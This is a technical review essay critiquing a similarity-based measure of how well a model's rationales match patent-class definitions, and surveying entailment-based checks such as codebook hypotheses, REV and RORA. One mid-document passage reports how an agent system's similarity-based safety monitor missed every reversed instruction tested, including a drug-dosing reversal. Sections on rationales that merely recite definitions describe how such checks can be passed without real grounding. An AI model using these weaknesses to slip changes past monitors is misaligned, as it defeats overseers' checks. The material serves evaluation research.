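The sigmoid has a side effect that is easy to miss. It is meant for numbers on both sides of zero, but the judge's ratings run only from 1 to 5. If the formula takes these ratings as they stand, even the worst rationale gets 0.731 from the judge, and the best gets 0.993. A patent therefore needs a high CEA to pass the 0.9 threshold, whatever the judge thinks:

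| Judge's rating | Value after the sigmoid | CEA needed if SC is 1 | CEA needed if SC is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.969 | Impossible |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.819 | 0.919 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.747 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.718 | 0.818 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.707 | 0.807 |

To pass, the three scores must add up to more than 2.7. Even with perfect self-consistency and the judge's top rating, CEA has to be above about 0.71. The same threshold applies to self-consistency because it has the same weight as CEA.

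The judge has much less influence. Raising its rating from 3 (partly correct, with logical gaps) to 5 changes the average by less than 0.014. In practice, the 0.9 filter acts on the two similarity scores, and the judge mostly blocks rationales rated 1 or 2.

At this threshold the weighting hardly matters either, because every patent that passes has a weight between 0.9 and 0.998. A trust score can't fall below 0.24 unless a similarity is negative, so the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 that Yoo and colleagues list among their candidates would remove almost no patents.

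### Problems with the evidence for CEA

The drop to 0.695 looks less convincing next to the other rows. The average of self-consistency and the judge does much worse than self-consistency alone (0.898) or the judge alone (0.844). Neither of those single scores includes CEA, so the absence of CEA can't explain why the combination does so badly.

A fixed threshold is also stricter for some combinations of scores than for others. With the judge alone, a threshold of 0.9 admits every rationale rated 3 or higher. With self-consistency alone, SC has to exceed 0.9, but when it is averaged with the judge's rating, an SC of 0.81 is enough for a rationale rated 5. The combination is therefore looser than self-consistency alone, which may explain part of the fall from 0.898. But it is stricter than the judge alone in nearly all cases, and it still does worse. The single-score rows are a better guide,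 and they show a real but modest advantage for CEA, whose exact-match accuracy is 0.024 higher than that of self-consistency.

The correlations have a more serious problem, because some of them are incompatible. If X and Y are two scores and H is the human rating, then:

corr(X + Y, H) = (sd(X) · corr(X, H) + sd(Y) · corr(Y, H)) / sd(X + Y)

When two scores both correlate positively with H, their average must correlate with H at least as well as the weaker one does, because the standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations. Self-consistency has a correlation of 0.623 and the judge 0.528, so the average of the two scores must have a correlation of at least 0.528, but the table gives 0.475. The average of self-consistency and CEA must have a correlation of at least 0.612, but the table gives 0.584.

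These figures must come from different samples or from some other way of combining the scores, or some of them are wrong. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the fall from 0.685 to 0.475 shouldn't count as evidence for CEA. The correlation of 0.612 for CEA alone doesn't depend on how the scores are combined, although it appears in the same table.

Some of the results also appear twice under different names. Yoo and colleagues compare their method with a baseline called self-consistency distillation, which scores 0.932 on micro-F1 and 0.354 on macro-F1. The "SC only" row has the same scores, although the paper describes the two differently. The baseline that uses a language model as a judge matches the "judge only" row (0.893 and 0.355). Even the label-only baseline, which uses no rationales, has the same scores as trust weighting without a threshold (0.821 and 0.401). Either these are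 the same runs, or the weighting made no difference to three decimal places.

Yoo and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 38.7% in macro-F1, but this compares a 3-billion-parameter student trained with their method to 0.6-billion-parameter baselines. A model five times the size would probably do better on rare classes even without the method. When the students are the same size, the method scores 0.404 and the best baselines score 0.401.

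The gain in micro-F1 is more reliable but smaller than it first appears. The full method scores 0.960, compared with 0.821 for labels alone, but distilling the teacher's reasoning without any filter already gives 0.942.

These scores are also far above older ones. Lee and Hsiang fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, and reached an F1 of 64.9% on USPTO-2M with IPC labels. With CPC labels and the text of the patents' claims, they reached 66.8%. *PatentSBERTa* (2021) lists a similar 66.5% for a task with 663 subclasses. Lee and Hsiang counted only the model's top prediction for each patent, which limits the score when a patent has several labels. This may explain some of the gap. CEA can't explain much of it, because the label-only baseline already scores well above the older results.

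### Why similarity is not entailment

CEA would not test entailment even if every number in the tables were right, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while entailment can hold in only one. *AWE* (2018) argues that a symmetric distance cannot faithfully represent the logical relation between a premise and a hypothesis, and therefore trains separate word embeddings for each.

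Yoda, Tsukagoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Sentence Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, represented each sentence as a probability distribution instead of a point. A distribution has a spread as well as a position, so comparing A with B can give a different result from comparing B with A. Their method estimates which of two sentences entails the other, a task they describe as difficult with ordinary embeddings.

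Similarity is also a matter of degree, so a rationale that establishes only three of a definition's four required conditions tends to score high, even though it doesn't entail the definition.

Negation is another weakness, and there is direct evidence about the encoder behind CEA. Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, tested 114 encoders on 3,152 short items. Each item gives a sentence such as "I'm guilty" and three candidates: "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". An encoder passes an item if the embedding of the true paraphrase, here "I'm not innocent", is the closest of the three to the embedding of the original sentence.

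The encoder that Yoo and colleagues use, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, picked the true paraphrase only 1.9% of the time, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. So it almost always placed a sentence with the opposite meaning closer to the original than the true paraphrase. Vahtola and colleagues examined the errors of a larger encoder of the same kind and found that it tended to pick the candidate that shared the most words with the original and ignore the "not".

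Most of the encoders trained on natural language inference did much better, and the best reached 93.6%. Replacing the encoder would therefore be an easy improvement to CEA, but these encoders can be weaker at recognising paraphrases. One scored 87.4% on this test but only 75.9% on a standard paraphrase test, where specialised models exceed 90%. Its similarity score would also still be symmetric.

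The items in that test are only a few words long, while a rationale can run to nearly sixty, but greater length doesn't seem to help. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars has a similarity of 0.96 to a near-copy that changes "may" to "may very well". Negating one of the two raises the similarity to 0.98. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most of the general-purpose encoders fail to rank a true paraphrase of a headline about polar bears and obesity above the headline's negation.

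*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) explains that a reversed statement often scores higher than a faithful rewrite because cosine similarity closely follows wording. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but they rephrase it by changing most of the words. In Frias's test texts, a reversed instruction shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, while a faithful rewrite shared about 6%.

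Frias examined a safety check in a working AI agent system. The check compares instructions before and after a rewrite and is meant to raise an alarm if the meaning has changed. It missed all 56 changes he tried. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and the similarity between the two versions was 0.96. The check did worst on changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "should" in place of "must". Quantities can also decide a patent class, as the proportions of ingredients do in C08L.

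In the same experiments, when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal amounts of shared wording, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher in roughly 80% to 90% of comparisons. Some encoders therefore represent meaning as well as wording. However, the best threshold shifted by between 0.11 and 0.56 depending on how much wording the texts shared, and a system with a single threshold doesn't account for this. The tests were small, with ten pairs of texts for each condition, but the problem applies directly to CEA. A rationale in a patent's own technical vocabulary may satisfy a definition while sharing hardly any words with it, and a rationale that simply recites the definition would score close to 1 for any patent.

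Exclusions combine these difficulties. In the example of the classroom desk that a model wrongly places in A47D, furniture for children, a rationale about a desk that grows with the child is already similar to the title. Adding the official exclusion of school benches and desks to the definition could well increase the similarity, because both texts would then contain the word "desk".

Nobody appears to have run this test on patent definitions, but search models have a similar problem with queries that state what the user does not want. *ExcluIR* (2024) tested existing methods on such queries and found that they performed poorly. Neither larger models nor training data from more domains solved the problem. Models that generate a document's identifier instead of comparing embeddings did better.

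Further training can reduce encoders' weakness on negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training them on sets of sentences, written by a language model, that differ in negation and in how strongly they commit to a claim. This might make CEA less likely to accept a rationale that contradicts the definition, but it would not show whether the rationale establishes every condition.

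A model trained for natural language inference doesn't always do better than cosine similarity. Frias tried one in place of the similarity check. It separated faithful rewrites from changed ones well on one set of texts, but did little better than chance on a set from a separate writing session. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) compares the two approaches on 212 pairs, each containing a correct answer and a false one that a person made up. Cosine similarity to the question picked out the correct answer in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the encoder, while an inference model did so in 57.5%.

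*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on a test with false answers from a language model. With thresholds set to catch about 95% of the false answers, a method based on OpenAI's embeddings also rejected every correct one. A combination of inference models rejected 57% of the correct answers, and GPT-4, by now an old model, rejected 7%.

Both tests concern whether an answer is factually correct, which is closer to grounding than to alignment. *Geometric Taxonomy* attributes the poor result for inference to this difference, since entailment is a weak stand-in for truth. But entailment is the relation to check when deciding whether a rationale establishes a definition.

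### Definitions written by a model, at a single level

CEA has another limitation that no encoder could fix. Its formula uses a one-sentence definition that a language model writes from the code alone, rather than the official definition. Yoo and colleagues' prompt asks for an "official" definition with no further explanation, but does not supply the official text.

According to USPTO's *G06F Electric Digital Data Processing* (2025), subclass G06F covers electrical arrangements for carrying out automated operations on electronic data. A limiting reference excludes computer systems based on specific computational models, which belong in the neighbouring subclass G06N. A one-sentence summary of G06F could easily mention digital data processing but leave out this exclusion. A rationale about the design of a neural network, which normally runs on a digital computer, would then look like a reasonable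 match for G06F.

Yoo and colleagues make a similar mistake themselves when they treat G06N as part of G06F. The two are siblings, and WIPO's *G06N Computing Arrangements Based on Specific Computational Models* (2025) and *G06F Electric Digital Data Processing* (2025) both place their subclass directly under G06, computing. The title of G06F also lists G06N in brackets as an exclusion. Someone who believes G06N lies inside G06F would take a rationale about neural networks as support for G06F as a broad but correct label, when it actually supports G06N.

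Using the official text would be better, but it would bring back the problem with negation. The USPTO defines G06N as covering computation "not based on a traditional mathematical model of computer". An encoder that gives little weight to "not" would place this definition close to a description of an ordinary computer, which the definition excludes.

CEA scores a rationale only against the subclass definition, but the detailed rules are often further down the hierarchy. For example, under a rule in the neural network entry within G06N, an invention that uses a neural network without describing the network itself belongs only in its field of application. A speech recogniser of that kind therefore belongs in G10L, which covers speech recognition. The rationale "the device uses a neural network to recognise speech" would probably be quite similar to a short definition of G06N, and nothing in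 such a definition would show that G06N is the wrong subclass.

CEA also compares the rationale only with the class that the model predicted. A score of 0.75 for G06F means little if the same rationale would score 0.80 for G06N. Scoring the sibling classes as well would take little extra compute, because the encoder needs to embed each definition only once. It would also remove the need for one threshold that suits all 637 subclasses. This comparison could catch a rationale that clearly describes a neighbouring class, but it would still be unreliable where only an exclusion separates the two classes.

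## Testing entailment with hypotheses written from the definitions

Another way to check a text against a definition is to turn the definition into separate statements and ask whether the text entails each one. A single unmet condition can then decide the result, whereas an embedding score blends it into the general resemblance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the definition of every class on the path, from the top class to the leaf, into its conditions and exclusions.
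2. Write each one as a short sentence, the hypothesis. One hypothesis for H04L would be "The signals are supplied in digital form."
3. Choose a text as the premise, either the document or the model's rationale.
4. Give each pair of premise and hypothesis to an NLI model, which returns scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction that add up to 1.
5. Combine the entailment scores into one score for the class.

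When a class definition excludes school furniture, the test needs a rule for texts that don't say whether an item is school furniture. For example, a text that describes a desk but never mentions schools fails if it must entail "The desk is not school furniture", but passes if only entailing "The desk is school furniture" counts against the class. The second, more lenient rule is fine for a cradle, which is unlikely to be school furniture, but risky for a desk, which could be.

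The lenient version also keeps "not" out of the hypotheses, which matters because official descriptions often contain negations. *Zero-Shot Hierarchical Classification on the Common Procurement Vocabulary Taxonomy* (2024), which matches public tenders to the classes of a procurement scheme, mentions that the more generic descriptions contain negations.

### Combining the scores

In an invented example, a checker tests two patents against H04L. One describes an analogue radio and fails the condition that the signals be digital. The other describes a digital link in vague terms, so it gets middling scores on every condition.

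| Hypothesis | Level | Analogue radio | Digital link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invention is electrical. | H | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| It is for communication. | H04 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| It transmits signals. | H04L | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| The signals are supplied in digital form. | H04L | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| *Average* | | 0.745 | 0.725 |
| *Product* | | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| *Minimum* | | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The average wrongly ranks the analogue radio above the digital link. A definition joins its conditions with "and", so high scores on three of them shouldn't make up for failing the fourth.

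The product ranks the two patents correctly, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects both. It also penalises depth, since ten conditions that score 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, and ten that score 0.90 each have a product of 0.35. A class such as H01F 1/053, the last in a chain of ten titles, would rarely pass.

The minimum has no such penalty, and it identifies the condition that failed. Probability theory also favours it here. If the scores s₁ to sₙ were true probabilities, then:

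P(all conditions hold) ≤ min(s₁, …, sₙ)

The product equals the probability that all the conditions hold only if they are independent, and conditions along a path usually aren't. For example, an invention that transmits digital signals necessarily transmits signals. When each condition implies the ones above it, the probability that all of them hold is that of the last condition, which is also the minimum.

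Where a definition offers alternatives, the checker should take the highest score among them before it combines the result with the rest.

To sort product reviews, *TaxoClass* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each class's entailment score by its parent's score. In the paper's worked example, a review scores 0.8 for "baby product" and 0.3 for "diapering" below it, so the path score for "diapering" is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. *TaxoClass* uses these path scores only to narrow down the candidates at each level. This is safer than applying a fixed threshold, because multiplying lowers the scores of classes at the same depth by a similar factor.

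Another of their illustrations shows that NLI scores don't behave like probabilities. A review of crib protectors scores 0.95 for "crib" but only 0.6 for the parent class, "nursery". If every crib product is a nursery product, the child class can't be more probable than the parent. Shen and colleagues use such gaps, treating a class as central to a document when it scores well above its parent and siblings. The gap is a problem for a test of definitions, though, because the minimum would be 0.6 and the checker would attribute this low score to a broad condition that the review plainly meets.

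### The cost of splitting a definition

The minimum has a serious weakness because one mistaken verdict can give a good text a low score. Huang (2026) measured how often this happens in *Atomic-SNLI*. The test set is a standard one for NLI, with image captions as premises and hypotheses written by crowdworkers. Huang split each hypothesis into single facts, had a small model judge each fact, and combined the verdicts in different ways.

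For hypotheses with three facts, the strict rule that the premise must entail every fact had a precision of 100% but detected only 20.69% of the entailed hypotheses. Averaging the probabilities for each verdict across the facts and choosing the highest detected 44.83%, with a precision of 72.22%. Judging the whole sentence at once did best, detecting 68.97% with a precision of 90.91%. The sample is small, since only 29 of the 149 three-fact hypotheses were entailed, and the three methods detected 6, 13 and 20 of them.

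Larger models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, tested six language models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, the newest from 2024, on 1,000 examples from the same test set. The models were right 82% to 90% of the time when they judged whole hypotheses. When the researchers derived the answer from the models' judgments of the parts, every model was less accurate, with scores between 75% and 85%.

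The advantage of splitting a hypothesis is that it shows which part the premise fails to support. One of their premises describes two young men climbing a tree, and the hypothesis is that two brothers are climbing a tree to get their Frisbee down. The premise entails that there are two people, but it leaves open whether they are brothers and whether there is a Frisbee. An overall verdict of "neutral" would not show which part caused it.

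A checker can also test both the whole hypothesis and its parts, then compare the verdicts. Llama 3 70B's verdicts on the parts were consistent with its verdict on the whole 89.5% of the time when the latter was correct, but only 46.3% of the time when it was wrong. The gap was narrower for GPT-4o (89.6% and 74.8%), but for all six models an error was more likely when the whole and the parts disagreed, so those cases are the ones to send to a person.

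### From label names to definitions

Classifying by entailment is older than current language models. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, wanted a classifier that could handle labels without training examples. They used the text as the premise and put each label into a template, such as "this text is about sports". The models were versions of BERT trained on general entailment datasets.

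They also tried definitions from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The hypothesis for "shelter" was then that the people in the text need a structure that provides privacy and protection from danger. Definitions alone worked much worse than label names. With three entailment models combined, accuracy on ten topics fell from 48.4% to 26.0%, and the F1 score on reports of emergencies fell from 38.3% to 14.4%. Using both names and definitions gave 45.7% and 38.0%, roughly the same as names alone.

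This result is a reason for caution about pasting definitions into a template. The models were weak by today's standards, and a dictionary entry inserted into a fixed sentence makes an awkward hypothesis. Yin and colleagues also suggest that labels such as "water" and "food" did well partly because they are common words that a system can easily match to the text. Some of the advantage of label names may therefore come from word matching, which doesn't help test a definition.

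*A Simple and Effective Framework for Strict Zero-Shot Hierarchical Classification* (Bhambhoria, Chen and Zhu, 2023) applies the method to taxonomies of research fields and beauty products. An entailment model scores every leaf with the hypothesis that the text "is related to" it. A language model then takes the text and the highest-scoring label and outputs a subject area or product category. The entailment model uses that output to select a label again.

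Accuracy averaged over the top one, three and five predictions rose slightly on research papers, from 61.09% to 61.78%, and fell slightly on the deeper product taxonomy, from 41.68% to 40.79%. The method makes little use of the hierarchy, since it tests only the leaf classes and not whether the text meets the conditions of the classes above them. Sibling classes ought to contradict one another, but adding contradictions to the prompt made the results worse.

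Since then, other kinds of model have overtaken NLI models at choosing labels. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models on 22 datasets without task-specific training. The best was a reranker, a model built to sort search results by relevance, with a macro-F1 of 0.72. General language models of 4 to 12 billion parameters reached up to 0.67, and NLI models stopped improving as they grew. These results matter less for checking definitions, because a reranker only has to rank the right label above the others, and it can do that by relevance alone. For example, a patent on school desks is highly relevant to the class for children's furniture, even though the definition of that class excludes school desks.

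### Hypotheses from an event codebook

*Leveraging Codebook Knowledge with NLI and ChatGPT for Zero-Shot Political Relation Classification* (Hu, Skorupa Parolin and colleagues, 2024) describes the most developed system of this kind, which classifies political news. It uses hypotheses written from the codebook for CAMEO and its simplified successor, PLOVER. Each item is a news sentence with a marked source and target, labeled by what the source did to the target. The paper's version of PLOVER has 15 root labels, such as AID, PROTEST and THREATEN, in four groups: verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict.

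Plain entailment is difficult to use here because the label depends on whether an act has happened. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* with three versions of a report about Salaheddine Sidhoum, an Algerian human rights activist who went on hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. The report of the strike is real, and they wrote the other two versions for comparison. The last column gives the hypotheses from Hu and colleagues' list that seem to fit each version best.

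| News report | Root label | Group | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| He announces that he will begin a hunger strike. | THREATEN | Verbal conflict | The source threatened to launch protests against the target. |
| He stages the hunger strike. | PROTEST | Material conflict | The source launched protests against the target. |
| He ends it after negotiations. | YIELD | Material cooperation | The source reduced protest against the target. |

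All three reports concern the same people and the same hunger strike, but the last is classed as cooperation rather than conflict. Entailment alone doesn't determine the right label. A person must have held a hunger strike to end one, so the report that he ended it entails that he protested, even though PROTEST is the wrong label.

Hu and colleagues encountered this problem in a sentence about Indonesian students who agreed to suspend demonstrations. The hypothesis that the students "protested against" the government scored 92.5%, because the sentence implies earlier protests. When they changed the wording to "increased protests against", the score dropped to 0.1%. The hypothesis for the correct label, that the students promised to reduce protests, scored 97.1%.

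To handle such cases systematically, they distinguish four *modes*: an act is done or under way, it is announced or hypothetical, it is reversed, or its reversal is announced. A table gives the label for each combination of act and mode. Providing aid is AID, promising it is AGREE, stopping it is SANCTION, and announcing that it will stop is REJECT. The labels for verbal acts change less across modes, so a demand is still labeled a demand even if the source only plans to make it.

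The system then works through a decision tree with three levels:

- *Context.* The NLI model scores 76 hypotheses about completed acts, roughly five for each root label. The system keeps the best few, for example the top three if they score within 0.1 of the highest.
- *Mode.* For the surviving labels only, the model scores hypotheses about announced acts. There are 58 of these in total, but a sentence usually needs only a few.
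- *Disambiguation.* Rules from the codebook settle overlaps between the labels that remain.

In another sentence about Indonesian students, they said they would stage mass demonstrations to demand political reforms. At the context level, "requested" scores 92.7% and "protested against" scores 92.5%, while "provided aid to" scores 0.8%. The mode level adds "threatened to protest against", which scores 97.3% and maps to THREATEN. The last level discards REQUEST because the codebook gives a protest priority over the demand it expresses. The final answer is THREATEN, reached with 77 comparisons instead of 134.

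There are two other main rules. The first lets hypotheses about peacekeeping forces override those about ordinary forces, so sending peacekeepers counts as AID rather than military mobilisation. The second subtracts about two percentage points from the scores of CONSULT, the label for meetings and talks, because many other acts imply that two parties met. An attack, for instance, implies that the attacker visited the target.

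The system picks a root label, which determines the broader group. Despite its name, the decision tree doesn't work down the taxonomy by first choosing between conflict and cooperation, and it doesn't multiply scores along a path.

### How much the decision tree contributes

The entailment system scored a macro-F1 of 82.4% on the root labels of a 1,033-example test set. The 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted with summaries of the label definitions, scored 61.5%. A version of BERT for political texts, trained on about 1,000 labelled examples, scored 86.7%.

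Hu and colleagues also tested simpler versions:

| Version | Macro-F1 on root labels |
|---|---|
| 18 hypotheses from label names | 50.8% |
| 222 label descriptions from the codebook, all compared at once | 55.7% |
| Context level only (76 hypotheses) | 78.2% |
| Context and mode | 79.4% |
| Context, mode and disambiguation | 82.4% |

They credit the tree structure for the improvement over the 222 descriptions. However, the context level alone accounts for 22.5 of the 26.7 points, and it is a shorter list of hypotheses with no tree below it. The mode level adds 1.2 points and the disambiguation rules add 3.0. The gain must therefore come largely from choosing and rewording the hypotheses, which is the part that depends on expert work, and from not mixing completed acts with announced ones.

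The test set may somewhat favour the method, because the hypotheses come from the CAMEO codebook, and 335 of the 1,033 examples come from that codebook and the PLOVER project's files.

He and colleagues later put a detailed codebook, with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases, into the prompts of four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models averaged 0.633 on the root labels of the same test set, compared with 0.824 for the entailment system. The best of them, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.718. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the NLI model inside the entailment system has only 355 million parameters. But all four language models are old and small by current standards, and a frontier model with the same codebook might well close the gap. He and colleagues also tested definition adherence by changing the codebook to see whether the predictions followed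 it.

### What changes when the rationale is the premise

All of these classifiers test the input, rather than a rationale, against the label or its definition. When Hu and colleagues' system assigns THREATEN, it can show which hypothesis scored highest, which helps trace errors. But it doesn't write a rationale that could be checked against the definition.

Measuring alignment requires using the rationale as the premise instead of the document, which can change the verdict in either direction. Suppose a model labels the report of the staged hunger strike as PROTEST and explains, "Sidhoum objects to abuses by the security forces." The report entails the hypothesis for PROTEST, but the rationale is neutral toward it, because a person can object without protesting. Now suppose the model gives the same label to the report that only announces the strike, and explains, "Sidhoum staged a hunger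 strike against the security forces." This rationale entails the hypothesis, although the report does not. A high score for the document therefore doesn't show that the rationale matches the definition.

As with CEA, a rationale that merely recites the definition would pass, since every statement entails itself.

There seems to be no published study that uses a classifier's rationale as the premise and the official definition of the predicted class as the hypothesis. The closest work is in research on reasoning and explanation.

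*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) tests whether one step of a model's reasoning supports a later conclusion. Under its instructions, the checker must treat that step as the only premise. It must not rely on shared words or topic, or assume that the conclusion is correct because it appears later. If the conclusion depends on a definition that the step doesn't contain, the checker must not report entailment. These instructions would need little change to work for rationales. The four verdicts (established, weakly motivated, unsupported and incompatible) would also suit rationales, because "weakly motivated" describes the antenna rationale for H04L quite well.

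Other work predicts a label from an explanation alone. *e-SNLI* (2018) describes a model that does this for NLI, and *NILE* (2020) includes a variant that uses generated explanations without seeing the original pair. If a model can predict the label from the explanation, the explanation must contain some information about the label. But the labels in these experiments are entailment, neutral and contradiction, and there are no class definitions for the explanations to match. *e-SNLI* also notes that the same explanation can correctly support different labels, depending on the input.

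*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) translates the texts into formal logic and has a theorem prover check the result. Given a premise about a woman playing the violin, the prover can derive that she is playing an instrument only by using the explanation, "A violin is an instrument," as an extra premise.

This suggests that, for classification, the checker could also take the rationale and the class definition together as premises, with "The item belongs to H04L" as the hypothesis. If the definition gives exactly the conditions for membership, this should give the same answer as testing the rationale against each condition. Using the whole definition as a premise keeps the official wording intact, while testing each condition separately shows which one is missing.

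### Neutral verdicts and missing background knowledge

Neutral verdicts will probably be the most common difficulty with a rationale. A document of several pages is likely to mention most of what a definition requires, but a sixty-word rationale leaves out many conditions, and the test returns neutral for each of them.

A neutral verdict can have several causes. The antenna rationale is neutral on digital signals because it omits the deciding fact, which is a real fault. A rationale about check bits in data packets may be neutral on "The invention is electrical" because the writer thought this too obvious to state. The NLI model may also miss that a rationale entails the condition, as the models in Huang's experiment often did.

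Explanations can usually leave out broad conditions inherited from the top of the taxonomy, but they should state the condition that separates a class from its siblings. It would be sensible to report the verdict for each condition and to treat "neutral" as a failure only for conditions near the leaf. This approach has limits, because in the school desk example the condition that decides between classes is also easy to leave out.

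*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a way to supply missing background knowledge. When earlier statements neither entail nor contradict a step of reasoning, a language model proposes extra premises from the context or from common sense, such as the premise that a father is a parent. The system translates these premises into logic, discards any that conflict with what it has already established, and combines the rest to check whether the step now follows.

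Adding missing premises to a rationale carelessly would repair the faults the test should find. If a capable model were asked what would make the antenna rationale support H04L, it could easily answer that the antenna sends digital signals, and nothing in the rationale would contradict that. A checker should therefore accept general facts, such as "a desk is furniture", but refuse any new claim about the particular item. It can use the class definition as a premise, but if it also takes facts from the patent, it is testing the patent again instead of the rationale.

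### Long definitions and hand-written hypotheses

NLI models mostly learn from short sentences, while official definitions are long and full of conditions. In the test set that Huang split into individual facts, 89.2% of the hypotheses contained a single fact, and only 27 out of 9,824 contained four or more. A model can do well on such data with very little training on hypotheses that combine several conditions.

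Legal definitions also contain rules that depend on one another. *LOGicalThought* (2025) uses hypotheses about contracts, tax law and clinical trials, many of which contain negations or "if" clauses. One is that if Alice is a head of household with a taxable income of $194,512 in 2017, she does not have to pay $57,509 in tax under a particular provision. To judge it, a checker has to find the right provision, calculate the tax and then account for the negation. Splitting the sentence into facts wouldn't help much, because the premise doesn't need to entail the "if" clause.

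Short hypotheses avoid some of these problems but lose part of the definition. PLOVER's PROTEST class covers civilian demonstrations, but the hypothesis "the source launched protests against the target" leaves out "civilian". The omission matters for blockades, because protesters who block a road fall under PROTEST, while armed forces who seal off a territory fall under COERCE. Hu and colleagues propose an extra rule for researchers who need this distinction. Without such a rule, a rationale could satisfy every hypothesis for a label and still not meet the label's definition.

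Writing hypotheses is manageable for a small scheme. Hu and colleagues estimate that it takes a few days, whereas labelling about 1,000 training examples takes months. If the codebook changes, an expert can edit one row of the table. They also acknowledge that finer categories need many more hypotheses, and that telling peaceful protests from riots might take as many hypotheses as there are keywords. At five hypotheses per class, the 61,397 subgroups of the IPC would need more than 300,000. Changing one or two words can also move a score from 92.5% to 0.1%.

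A language model could draft that many sentences, but it might drop an exclusion just as easily as when it writes a one-sentence definition for CEA. The same entailment test can check the drafts, with the official definition as the premise and each drafted condition as the hypothesis. This would catch conditions the language model invented, but someone would still have to compare the list with the official text to find any it left out.

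## Checking the rationale against the input as well as the definition

If a test compares a rationale only with the definition, a model can pass it by copying the definition. Suppose a model wrongly assigns a patent on an analogue amplifier to H04L and explains, "The invention transmits signals supplied in digital form." This rationale repeats the official definition almost word for word, so it would do well on both CEA and an entailment test, whatever the patent contains.

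Comparing this rationale with the patent would show that it is false. The same sentence would be true of a patent on digital data packets, but it would still be a poor rationale because an examiner couldn't tell from it which part of the invention meets the definition. A checker therefore has to catch rationales that only recite the definition, whether or not they are true of the input.

Some methods encourage a model to recite the class definition. In Self-Filtered Distillation, Yoo and colleagues tell the teacher model to keep its reasoning "aligned with the CPC subclass definitions", and CEA then rewards similarity to a definition. They also tell the teacher to ground its reasoning in the patent, and their sample answer mentions a wrench's jaws and handle. But the sample ends by asserting that these features align with B25B, and a model could make that kind of assertion about any patent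 and any class. The judge model isn't given the definition, so it has to recall what each class covers. No step of the method compares the patent, the rationale and the definition together.

*Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting* (2026) uses a check that is even easier to pass. Its model predicts one of three damage levels and writes a rationale. A simple program searches the rationale for a damage level, starting with the concluding statement, and counts the rationale as aligned if that level matches the prediction. If the model predicted level 2, a rationale that said only "The damage level is 2" would pass. The paper presents this only as a consistency check, but the name of the score, "label-reasoning alignment", suggests a stronger test.

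### Measuring what a rationale adds

Research on question answering encountered empty explanations earlier. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) proposed comparing each rationale with a *vacuous* one that only combines the question and the answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." A useful rationale would add information, such as that cold slows spoilage.

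REV uses two evaluator models. One, g′, sees only the vacuous rationale b, while the other, g, also sees the actual rationale r. The score for an input x with label y is the difference in how strongly they predict the label:

REV(x, y, r) = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

If the rationale raises the label's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. A score near zero means the rationale adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means it lowers the label's probability.

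On multiple-choice questions, REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human raters. Two older measures, based on whether the rationale helps a model answer correctly, gave high scores to vacuous rationales. REV gave very low scores to the human explanations in e-SNLI, many of which follow a template such as "A implies B".

However, REV doesn't measure whether a rationale is true, and it can give a high score to a good argument for a wrong label. Chen, Brahman and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 and LaMDA, two early language models. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their rationales had similar average REV scores, 0.92 and 0.99.

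Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found another weakness. The vacuous rationale contains the answer, so an evaluator that reads it may already be nearly certain, which leaves little for the real rationale to add. They also found that simply restating the question earned a REV score of 0.436. Their own measure, RORA, uses the question alone as the baseline and tries to remove the words that give away the label:

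S(R) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R without R_L)

Here X is the question, Y the label, R the rationale and R_L the part of it that leaks the label. H is the evaluator's remaining uncertainty about the label. It isn't possible to cut R_L out cleanly, so RORA approximates the formula in three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. The words it relies on most count as leaks, on the assumption that such a model can find shortcuts but can't follow an argument.
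2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label. "The answer is True" can become "The answer is False", while the rest of the rationale mostly stays the same.
3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in some versions but not in others.

The RORA score is then the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x), where the probability with the rationale comes from this evaluator and the other from a model that sees only the question. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the corrections made a large difference:

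| Rationale | REV | RORA without its corrections | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, written by people | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, plus "The answer is True" | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |

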